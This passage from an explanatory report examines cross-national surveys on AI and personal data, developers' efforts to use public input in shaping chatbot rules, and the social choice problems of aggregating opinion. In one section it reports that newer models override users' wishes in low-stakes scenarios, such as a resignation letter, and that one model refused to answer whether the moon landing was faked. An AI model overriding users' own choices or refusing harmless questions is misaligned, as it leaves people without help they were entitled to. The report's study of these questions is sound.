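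The 25% in Southern Europe are puzzling. They preferred to have technology companies collect their data and drug companies use it, and, unlike almost everyone else, they liked schemes better without any review. The Southern sample had only 697 people, so this result needs repeating before anyone draws conclusions about Italian and Spanish attitudes from it.

Some of the difference between north and centre may also be due to timing. The researchers surveyed Britain, Norway, Sweden and Iceland in the second half of 2020 and the other eight countries between April and August 2021, at a different stage of the pandemic. The study omitted Eastern Europe, and its samples matched each population only on age and gender.

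### Trust in companies and general mood

Ipsos covers more of the world but asks much simpler questions. It surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 online in March and April 2026. Most of its questions measure people's general mood about AI or their comfort with particular uses, and only one asks about personal data:

| Question | Highest | Lowest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust companies that use AI to protect my personal data | India 74% | France 26% | 48 |
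| Products that use AI should have to disclose it | Indonesia 91% | Japan 68% | 23 |
| Comfortable with AI screening job applicants | China, India 76% | France 18% | 58 |
| AI has more benefits than drawbacks | China 85% | Canada 34% | 51 |
| AI makes me excited | China 83% | Canada 26% | 57 |
| AI makes me nervous | Canada 67% | Israel 30% | 37 |

Countries agree most on disclosure, the only item in the table about a rule. Average support of 80% leaves less room for countries to differ, but even in Japan two-thirds want companies to disclose their use of AI. Countries may also agree more about consent than about whether to trust companies with data. In YouGov's November 2026 poll, opposition to AI training without permission varied by only 14 points across six countries. On Ipsos's question about trusting companies with data, the same six range from 26% in France to 61% in Italy.

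A country's level of excitement about AI is a poor guide to its trust in companies. In South Korea, 74% of people are excited about AI products, but only 36% trust the companies with their data. In Italy, only 47% are excited, but 61% trust the companies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025) found a similar gap between trust in AI chatbots (55%) and trust in AI companies (about 34%) among people in 70 countries.

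The *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), reached people whom online surveys miss. Its polling agency, GeoPoll, questioned about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, by telephone everywhere except Germany and the United States, where it polled online. About a quarter of respondents had no more than primary education.

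UNDP's questionnaire, *AI & Human Development Survey 2025* (2025), asked people how confident they were that AI systems are currently "designed to act in the best interest of society". Del Valle's *A UN survey of 21 countries* reports that 83% of people in China and 37.5% in the United States "trust AI", though the question was narrower than that. The United States may not have the lowest figure, since Ammachchi's *UNDP* also lists Germany, Australia and Greece as countries where only a minority were confident. More than 60% were confident in Kyrgyzstan, Egypt, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. UNDP did not ask about personal data, consent or AI companies, so its results concern only general mood and confidence in government.

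### Asia, Africa and Latin America

The polls on permission described earlier come from Europe and the United States. The Ipsos and UNDP surveys don't show whether people in China, India, South Korea, Brazil or Nigeria hold similar views, because neither included a question about whether developers should need consent.

There is some direct evidence from Japan, but it comes from artists. Automaton's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat"* reports that 26.6% of those surveyed wanted AI training on creative work "prohibited in principle". When asked about ways to share AI revenue, 33.3% agreed with none of them. Automaton calls this the majority answer, but it was only the most common one. Like the Western artists who didn't want payment but objected to commercial use, many of these artists seem to want something that a royalty can't provide. The survey doesn't show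 what the Japanese public thinks. Kanoh's *What Determines Acceptance of the Generative AI Age?* uses an October 2023 panel survey of 1,528 people in Japan, but that survey measured how far they welcomed the spread of generative AI, not what they thought of its training.

Japan also shows why "Asia" is too broad a category, because whether its views resemble China's or France's depends on the question. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes the Japanese as more pessimistic about AI than people in other Asian countries. Only 30% told Ipsos that they trust companies with their data, close to the French and Canadian figures. Yet in UNDP's survey, 65% of Japanese respondents were confident that AI is designed in society's interest, far more than in most other rich countries.

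### Why raw gaps mislead

Ipsos warns that its samples in 15 of the 32 countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. These include China, India, Indonesia, Thailand and South Africa, which are among the most favourable to AI. South Africa is also the only African country in the survey. Ipsos found that people with higher incomes are the most positive about AI, so its figures for these countries are probably too favourable.

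Differences in survey methods may explain why two polls of Brazilians seem to disagree. Ipsos found more Brazilians excited about AI (52%) than nervous (41%). Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found about half more concerned than excited, among the highest shares in 25 countries. Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face and asked them to weigh the two feelings against each other, while Ipsos asked about each feeling separately.

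Better sampling would probably not remove the divide between richer and poorer countries. BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* reports on a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, led by Melbourne Business School, which found that three in five people trust AI in emerging economies and two in five in advanced ones. This survey was also online, and its Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and educated. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. UNDP's telephone interviews suggest the same divide, but people tend to give more positive answers to a live interviewer than on a screen, and the Americans and Germans answered on a screen. This difference in method can't explain the low confidence in Australia and Greece, where GeoPoll surveyed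 people by telephone.

Translation can also shift answers. UNDP's survey used 36 languages, and even a simple word like "excited" is hard to translate. Its literal German equivalent, *aufgeregt*, can also mean nervous, so using it would blur the distinction between Ipsos's questions about excitement and nervousness. With a word closer to "enthusiastic", respondents would need a stronger feeling to agree than they would in English.

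People in different countries may also be judging different things. According to IT-Online, 53% of Japanese adults and 12% of Kenyans told Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI. Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes* (2025) reports that in the less developed countries in UNDP's survey, only 14.4% had used AI for health, education or work in the past month. A confident answer from someone with little experience of AI may express hope for progress in general.

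Trust in government also complicates the comparison. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of Singaporeans and 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. A Singaporean may accept AI screening of job applicants because they expect the state to punish abuses, while an American with the same view of the technology may be less comfortable because they expect nobody to punish them. That difference in comfort is real, but it partly reflects what people think of their governments. Where criticising official policy is risky, some people may also overstate their confidence to a telephone interviewer.

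### Measurement invariance

A question has measurement invariance if people with the same opinion are equally likely to give each answer, whichever country they live in. Without it, a difference in percentages between countries may not reflect a difference in opinion. A common cause of this problem is agreement bias, the habit of agreeing with a statement regardless of its content.

Suppose 40% of people in each of two countries really trust companies with their data. In country A, 5% of people agree with any statement put to them, and in country B 30% do. Everyone else answers sincerely, and 40% of them trust companies with their data.

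| Statement | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| "I trust companies with my data" | 5 + 0.95 × 40 = 43% | 30 + 0.70 × 40 = 58% |
| "I do not trust companies with my data" | 5 + 0.95 × 60 = 62% | 30 + 0.70 × 60 = 72% |

A survey with only the first statement would make country B look 15 points more trusting than country A, while one with only the second would make it look 10 points less trusting. Using both statements reveals how many people agree with anything. The shares agreeing with each statement add up to 105% in A and 130% in B, so 5% of people in A and 30% in B agree regardless of what the statement says.

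Statisticians usually test for invariance by asking several questions about the same opinion and checking whether the answers relate to one another in the same way in each country. If the questions are all favourable statements, a country where people tend to agree with any statement will score higher on all of them, which looks like a real difference of opinion. The test therefore needs some unfavourable statements too. It can't be done on a single question, such as the one Ipsos asked about personal data.

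Two of the Ipsos statements partly contradict each other. In India, 63% agreed that they trust AI tools and so don't check their work, and 67% agreed that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway. At least 30% therefore agreed with both, though some of these people may have meant both answers. Even if 30% of Indian respondents agree with everything and no French ones do, excluding them would lower India's 74% on data protection to (74 − 30) / 0.70 ≈ 63%. The gap with France would shrink from 48 points to 37, which is still large.

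Agreement bias also can't explain differences on questions where there is no statement to agree with. When Ipsos asked whether AI would make the national economy better, worse or neither, 77% of respondents in China said better, compared with 14% in Canada.

The European health experiment is less affected by this problem than an ordinary poll. A person who accepts every scheme makes a country look more willing to share, but doesn't affect the estimate of how much consent or marketing matters, because that estimate depends on people who accept some schemes and reject others. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of which features Europeans care about than of which region is most willing to share.

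### Differences between countries and within them

Even when the gap between two countries is measured perfectly, most of the disagreement can be within them. About three quarters of people in India say they trust companies with their data, compared with about a quarter in France, so opinion is divided in both countries. All the variation would be between the countries if everyone in India trusted companies and nobody in France did.

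The standard way to separate differences between countries from differences within them is to divide up the variance, which measures how spread out the answers are. For a yes-or-no question on which a share p say yes, the variance is p(1 − p). With all 32 countries counted equally, 47% agreed with Ipsos's statement on data protection, so the total variance is 0.47 × 0.53 ≈ 0.249. The variance of the 32 national percentages is 0.015.

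0.015 / 0.249 ≈ 6%

The other 94% is variation among people in the same country. Some of that exists only because many people would answer differently on another day. If about two-thirds of the variation reflects stable opinions, roughly what the Annenberg surveys found for Americans' general view of AI, the countries' share rises to about 10%.

A national percentage is therefore a weak guide to any one person's view. If a respondent's country is unknown, the best guess about whether they agreed with the statement is "no", which is right 53% of the time. If the country is known, the best guess is the majority answer there, which is right 61% of the time. Similarly, in the health experiment, predicted acceptance of the technology company's scheme ranged from 58% to 68% across the three regions but from 9% to 98% across the four groups, all of which were present in every region.

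National figures are still useful for some purposes, such as making laws. A parliament has to set one rule for a whole country, so it matters whether a quarter or three-quarters of voters trust the companies it would regulate. National figures are much less useful for deciding what to do with one user's data. If a chatbot company used Ipsos's results to turn data sharing on for Indian users and off for French users, it would misjudge the trust of about a quarter of its users in each country.

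## How have AI developers used public input to decide how models behave?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each run or joined a study that asked a thousand or more people how chatbots should answer. The results have shaped an experimental model, some wording in OpenAI's rulebook and a public dataset. Researchers chose the questions in each study, and OpenAI's staff decided which of the public's wishes to follow in its rulebook.

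### Ratings and written rules

People's preferences reach a chatbot by two main routes, both after pre-training. In the first, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that a second model, fitted to those choices, scores highly. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

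P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a user asks about a failing business, and 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer while 40 prefer a gentle one. The second model fits these choices by scoring the blunt answer ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 points higher. Training the chatbot for high scores then makes it blunter with everyone, including people who prefer gentle answers. The ratings also don't record whether the 40 slightly preferred the gentle answer or found the blunt one unbearable. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) add in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that raters have no way to give reasons or to separate what they like from what they think would be good for the public.

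The second route is a set of written principles. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model compares answers using a list of principles called a constitution, which includes instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The model's choices replace many human ratings. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public document with a few fixed rules and many defaults that users can change.

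By default, a small and unusual group supplies the preferences on both routes. Raters have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, according to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale. Company staff write the principles. Anthropic's 2023 constitution borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from principles that other organisations had proposed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can suggest a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Developers in many countries now publish such documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write one.

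### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write principles for how a model should behave. They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They screened out the people who knew least about AI, those who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with anyone, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

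Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The team supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. In total, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person.

The team then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. One statement it removed as irrelevant was that the AI should report illegal activity, which chatbots couldn't do in 2023. AI agents can now send emails, so a team repeating the exercise would have much less reason to remove that statement.

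To choose among the 275, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that did. The size of the groups makes no difference to the score, which gives a small group considerable power. In an invented example with 900 people in group A and 100 in group B:

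| | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 98% | 60% | 94% | 0.59 |
| Statement 2 | 87% | 87% | 87% | 0.76 |

The cut-off in the real exercise was about 0.72, so only the second statement would qualify, although more people agree with the first. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off there to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.

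Huang and colleagues report that participants mostly agreed about how chatbots should behave. For the typical statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. But few people will vote against an AI being respectful or truthful. They are more likely to disagree about what it should do when the truth is hurtful. The exercise didn't ask participants how to weigh one principle against another, and the researchers acknowledge that they left those trade-offs to the model.

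Next, the team reworded the statements as instructions and trained two models, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and ease of use, including for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

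The two models performed almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. Raters slightly favoured the Anthropic version on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning 53 comparisons in 100. The public version relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test. The test checks whether a model falls back on a stereotype when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The public version was also more likely to discuss factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists are sure it wasn't, while the Anthropic version refused to answer.

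On political questions, however, the public version's answers resembled Americans' opinions slightly less than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public version declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't repeat their political views. A developer therefore can't judge whether a model follows the public's wishes by checking how closely its opinions match those in polls.

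It is also unclear whether the content of the principles caused the differences between the models. Anthropic's constitution repeats itself (the word "harmless" appears six times), whereas the team merged similar statements in the public one. That repetition could explain some of the difference in behaviour. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

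### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI began with pilot studies of about 1,000 people, which it mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a fuller study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

OpenAI asked these people to judge examples instead of principles. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

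The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it appears. If it measures how often the model and participants put two answers in the same order, guessing would produce 50%. GPT-5 Thinking was also trained on human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably affected its rankings, so it might have agreed with participants nearly as often without the Model Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers with no rules, or with another company's rules.

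The researchers tried two methods of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. Only the researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read the responses of a million people.

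OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its rules on political content meant for a broad audience. It refused to allow political content tailored to particular groups and postponed a decision on erotica for adults.

OpenAI justified its caution partly by pointing to risks that participants couldn't have seen in single examples, such as mass political manipulation. This is fair, since someone who accepts one leaflet aimed at young renters hasn't approved ten million leaflets, each written for one voter. But OpenAI didn't go back to participants with that argument or with the final proposals. They might have accepted the refusal or suggested a limit on numbers. OpenAI also said in advance that the public was less likely to change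 rules that ranked higher in the document, so participants had most influence over the defaults, which users can often change anyway.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published results from a second round. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, it says that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024 and that it is still investing in collective alignment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a rewrite on 29 October 2026, built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. Like the UK government's consultation on copyright, such an invitation can identify problems but can't show how many people share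 a view.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users give instructions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The deletions include whole sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious. OpenAI treated these as matters of style, but Mowshowitz thinks they are much more than that. A survey like the one in 2025 could have shown which of these instructions most users agree with.

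### People can choose only from the answers they see

The results of any method that asks people to choose between answers depend on who wrote the answers. When users tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss, some would want it to mention their faith and others would want a secular reply. If the developer's model writes only secular replies for raters to compare, their choices can't show that any of them wanted a religious one.

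*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people recruited by YouGov in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers, two expressing opposite values and one balancing them. The fourth was the standard answer of Meta's model Llama.

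Most of the requests tested two differences in values that stand out in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One is between traditional and religious values and secular ones, and the other is between economic and physical security and self-expression. Choosing the traditional or security answer scored 0, the secular or self-expression answer 1, and the balanced answer 0.5. Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's scores, excluding the times they chose Llama's answer. They then had 21 leading models answer the same requests and used another model to score the answers.

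In every country, people's average scores were spread widely around the middle. The models' English answers were nearly all secular and in favour of self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's scores. The researchers counted a person as matched if she scored at least as high on each scale as the lowest-scoring of the 21 models on that scale. The 41% therefore doesn't measure how many people were satisfied with the models' answers, because it leaves out people just below the line even if they would be happy with the nearest model, and includes people far above it even if every model is more traditional than they are.

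People's scores also contain more random variation than the models' scores. A participant saw about 14 requests on the two scales, or about seven for each if they were evenly divided. Someone with no leaning who picked among the three answers at random would typically end up about 0.15 away from the middle, so the public's real opinions are less spread out than the scores. Random variation can't explain why the models were all on the same side of the middle. The models leaned less in that direction in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

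The researchers' solution is simple. Developers usually get several answers by running a model repeatedly with some randomness, and the answers tend to be alike. Asking a model instead to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" made the sets far more varied:

| Sets of four with at least one answer that is | Usual method | Asking for diverse values |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
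| Focused on security | 30% | 53% |

Other models learned more about people's differing values from one model with this instruction than from 21 models using the usual method. Meta has released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons collected this way. Opinion polls have the same problem. Australians' support for strict regulation of AI rose sharply once Talbot Mills Research left out the middle option. In 2025, OpenAI partly allowed for the problem by writing three of its four answers to reflect different opinions, though its researchers still chose those opinions.

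### In people's own words

Researchers can avoid the problem by letting people write whatever they like. The PRISM dataset contains people's views on chatbots and their conversations with them. It also includes short instructions that 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, of the University of Oxford, sorted the instructions by the values people mentioned.

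Truthfulness was the most requested value, chosen by 49% of participants, followed by friendliness and support (23%), and usefulness and politeness (22% each). Those who asked for truthfulness often meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them draw their own conclusion, some wanted expert consensus with sources, and a few wanted unpopular facts without "political correctness". A chatbot that gives only the expert consensus on a vaccine would annoy people who wanted unpopular facts, even though it would satisfy those who wanted expert consensus.

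Some requests directly conflict. Of the 15% who mentioned how human an AI should seem, 57% wanted it more human and 33% didn't. Of the 11% who mentioned limits on what it will say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, some calling them censorship. Many instructions also had conditions, such as avoiding aggressive language unless the user asks for it. People can state that kind of rule in a written principle, but not by rating two finished answers.

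The percentages are rough. The instructions averaged 40 words, so people wrote down what came to mind. Someone who didn't mention honesty may well have taken it for granted. Two people who independently sorted the same sample of instructions agreed only moderately. The study is better evidence that "truthful" is ambiguous than that exactly half the public wants models to be truthful.

### Choosing between five values

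When people write a list of wishes, they don't have to give anything up. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, who work for the company Kera Health Platforms, made them choose. They recruited Americans through Prolific and kept 1,649 after exclusions. Each person read ten scenarios, one for every possible pairing of safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity, and chose between two ways for an AI to respond. Mitic and colleagues gave the same scenarios to AI models, in 21 different wordings, and analysed the 23 models whose choices were consistent enough. A value's weight is the share of consistent choices that it won:

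| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first | Highest weight in any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 | 39% |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 | 33% |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 | 16% |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 | 26% |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 | 38% |

No value came first for a majority of people. About 37% put autonomy or helpfulness first, which none of the models did.

Participants saw each scenario twice, with the order of the options reversed, and made the same choice 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If everyone were equally consistent on every scenario, 79% would mean making one's usual choice about 88% of the time (0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79). That is close to how consistently people decided who should get a kidney in the hardest cases of Boerstler and colleagues' study. But the survey took only about 14 minutes, so it can't show whether people's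 choices stay the same over days or weeks. People also took longer on the scenarios where they switched, which suggests that they found both options about equally good.

The table depends heavily on how the researchers defined each value. In one scenario, a user with little money saved wants help to resign after a bad day at work. Writing the letter straight away counts as autonomy, and explaining the financial risks first counts as helpfulness, but many people would call writing the letter the helpful response. Each value appears in only four scenarios, so relabelling one or two of them could change which value ranks first for a person or a model.

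The number of scenarios also explains why no model in the paper gives any single value more than half of the weight. A value that appears in four scenarios out of ten can account for at most 40% of a model's choices if the model is consistent on all ten. The model that gave safety the most weight, at 39%, was close to that maximum. Only a model that was inconsistent on several scenarios could have exceeded 50%, and the researchers excluded the least consistent models.

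Mitic and colleagues took safety, helpfulness and honesty from earlier work on alignment, and added autonomy and equity because governance documents often mention them. They acknowledge leaving out other values, including cultural appropriateness and environmental impact. OpenAI's five values of October 2026 include human agency, which is close to autonomy, but equity is not one of the headings.

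Some results would stay the same if the list of values were different. People's choices in the ten existing scenarios would not change, and a model that ranks honesty above autonomy would still do so if the researchers added privacy. But some of the people who now put safety first might then put privacy first, which would reduce the 32.6%. The share of people without a matching model, now 37%, would also change, and could rise or fall depending on how models treat the new value. No value has a majority, but that is also more likely with five values than with two.

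The study may be most useful for tracking models over time. In five of six model families, the newest version tested gave autonomy less weight than the oldest did, mainly in low-stakes scenarios such as the resignation letter. Developers can easily defend a model that overrides a user's wishes when someone could get hurt, but these results suggest that newer models also do so when the main risk is that the user will regret a decision.

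### Consent and payment

The questions in these projects were all about what a finished model should say or do. None of the projects was designed to find out whether people think developers should need permission to train on their data, or should pay for it. Huang and colleagues observe that people whose writing is in the training data have had no meaningful say in the resulting systems, but their exercise gave participants a say only over the model's principles.

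The PRISM participants could have raised the subject themselves, but only 41 of the 1,500 mentioned even the related issue of privacy. This is weak evidence that they don't care, because the question was about how an AI should behave, and its developer collects the data before the AI does anything.

Participants in the Polis exercise could have proposed that AI should not learn from anyone's work without permission. The team would probably have counted that statement as irrelevant under its rules, because every principle had to fit the form "Choose the response that…", and choosing a response cannot remove a person's work from the training data.

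## Should public opinion decide whose preferences AI systems are aligned to?

Even if a perfect survey found that 80% of people in every country want AI developers to ask before training on anyone's work, lawmakers would still have to decide whether developers ought to ask. Public opinion is a good reason to prefer one rule over another when a single rule has to cover everybody, but it is a much weaker reason to use the data of someone who has said no.

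### Why opinion can't settle the question alone

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that studying what people do or believe cannot by itself show what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken. Large majorities have been badly mistaken before, as in the once widespread belief that women should be subordinate to men, an example given by Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They add that a preference for saving one's own ethnic group in an emergency should count for nothing, however many people share it.

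The best-known attempt to draw ethics from a survey is the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should hit when it can't avoid a crash. It collected about 40 million decisions, and researchers used such answers to estimate how much more respondents valued a young person's life than an old person's. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that such an estimate measures only what individuals prefer. A bigger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the preference is morally right.

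Ignoring the public doesn't solve the problem either. As Gabriel points out, developers can't align a model with values themselves, only with somebody's beliefs about values. If they ignore the public's beliefs, they will rely on those of the company's staff.

### The case for counting it

Democratic legitimacy is the most important reason to give public opinion weight. Gabriel thinks people would still disagree about morality even if someone discovered the true theory, because evidence and argument wouldn't persuade everyone. A developer that built its own theory into a powerful model would be imposing it on people who reject it. A vote can make a rule binding even on those who dislike it, since each of them had an equal say.

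A poll gives a rule much less legitimacy than a vote does. Voters know the result will bind them, and they can hear both sides campaign first. The Americans who answered YouGov's question about the open internet had no reason to think their answers would decide anything. Savulescu and colleagues note that an unpopular law can still be legitimate if the public took part in making it, for instance by electing the legislators. They treat public support as one reason in a policy's favour, which other reasons can outweigh.

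Opinions are also evidence of people's interests. The British focus group participant who had had their bipolar diagnosis used against them knew something about leaks of health data that an engineer might not. But this evidence is patchy. People can't report a threat they have never heard of, and many of the British adults in DSIT's survey knew nothing about how developers use data to train AI. Gabriel, citing the economist Amartya Sen, adds that people who have had little tend to expect little. If no company has ever paid an illustrator for reusing her pictures, she may tell a pollster that she wants nothing, but her answer would be poor evidence of what she is owed.

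Large groups may also judge better than small ones. If each person independently has a 55% chance of being right about whether a rule is fair, the majority in a group of 1,001 people will be right about 99.9% of the time. But if each person has only a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. This result, Condorcet's jury theorem, also requires people's mistakes to be independent, and a slanted survey question breaks that condition by biasing everyone's answers in the same direction.

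Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the argument is circular unless it has some standard other than majority opinion for what makes an answer better. Savulescu and colleagues offer a more modest version, in which a moral judgment gains support if people in different cultures share it and nobody has traced it to a prejudice. The polls on permission come mostly from Europe and the United States, so they don't yet pass that test.

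### Whose opinions, and how to measure them

A developer that wants to follow public opinion must decide whose views count, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them. Baum calls these choices standing, measurement and aggregation. The public can't make them for the developer, because someone first has to decide who belongs to the public. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage, which men voted to allow in the United States and elsewhere.

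Several groups have a claim to standing on questions about training data:

| Group | What they have at stake | What surveys show |
|---|---|---|
| People whose data a developer uses | Privacy and control | General polls include them, but few know which datasets they are in |
| Creators | Income and credit | 91% of ALCS's writers say training should require their permission |
| Users | Better models and private chats | Americans would pay about $3 a month to keep their chats out of training |
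| Non-users | Decisions that models make about them | In CCIA's British poll, opponents of training led by about 35 points |
| Future people | Medical benefits, and the rules they inherit | Nobody can survey them |

The choice of group can decide the outcome. In CCIA's poll, supporters led by 14 points, largely because AI users outnumber non-users. Giving the two groups equal weight would have cut the lead to about one point.

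*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that groups may need different weights at different stages of development. Writers might count for more when a developer selects its data than when it decides how a chatbot should discuss medicine. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic process to set the weights, perhaps through a council advised by experts, but this leaves open the question of who would choose the council.

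Future people are the hardest group to represent. Baum argues that they could vastly outnumber the living and that leaving them out risks serious injustice. Someone alive today would have to speak for them. That person could support letting a developer train a cancer model on today's scans without permission, because future patients may benefit from it, or oppose it, because future people may inherit a world in which nobody expects developers to ask.

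Baum illustrates the problem of measuring preferences with an imagined environmentalist who drives fast. A driverless car would learn to drive fast if it copied her, but slowly if it asked her how it ought to drive. The same problem arises with a chatbot user who thinks developers should ask for consent first but never opens the settings page. A company would count her as consenting if it went by her behaviour, but not if it went by her answers.

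The way researchers measure preferences can greatly affect the results. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The yearly discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes future benefits worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worth nothing. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in how the researchers measured the rates.

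A developer could instead try to work out what people would want if they were rational and well informed. This would remove some errors, but as Gabriel notes, it means correcting the preferences people express. A company with a financial interest in the answer is poorly suited to making those corrections.

### A voting cycle

Even if everybody agrees on who counts and how to measure their views, combining them can fail. Take three possible rules: opt-in, a paid opt-out (developers must pay the people who stay in) and free use, which requires neither permission nor payment. Three groups of equal size rank the rules as follows:

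| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Opt-in | Paid opt-out | Free use |
| Group B | Paid opt-out | Free use | Opt-in |
| Group C | Free use | Opt-in | Paid opt-out |

All three rankings are reasonable. Group A cares most about control. Group B wants a share of the money, and fears that opt-in would leave developers with too little data. Group C would prefer no restrictions, but objects more to payment than to consent because it expects big publishers to get most of the money.

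Groups A and C prefer opt-in to a paid opt-out, A and B prefer a paid opt-out to free use, and B and C prefer free use to opt-in. Whichever rule a government adopts, two-thirds of the public would prefer the same alternative.

Suppose two-thirds of the public prefer rule A to rule B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Three campaign groups, each backing a different rule, could then each commission an honest poll with two options and report a two-thirds majority for their side. If a parliament with the same preferences votes on two of the rules and then puts the winner against the third, the third will always win, so whoever sets the order of votes can choose which rule becomes law.

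The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule escapes every problem of this kind. When there are at least three options, a rule that uses only people's rankings can't meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking, whatever people's views are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
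- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into group decisions, offers ways to live with this. One is to give up the third condition. The Borda count, for example, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. If the groups have 40, 35 and 25 members, the majorities still run in a circle, but the points produce a winner:

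Opt-in: 40 × 2 + 35 × 0 + 25 × 1 = 105

Paid opt-out: 40 × 1 + 35 × 2 + 25 × 0 = 110

Free use: 40 × 0 + 35 × 1 + 25 × 2 = 85

The paid opt-out won. But if free use, which came last, had not been an option, opt-in would have won by 65 votes to 35. Opt-in would also have won if only first choices had counted.

Another way out exists if everyone sees the options as points on one scale and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, because cycles then can't arise. On a scale from most to least personal control, the paid opt-out is in the middle. Groups A and B fit this pattern, but C puts the middle option last. If C ranked it second, the paid opt-out would beat both alternatives by two groups to one. None of the polls described above asked people to rank all three rules, so it is unknown whether real opinion on training data forms a cycle.

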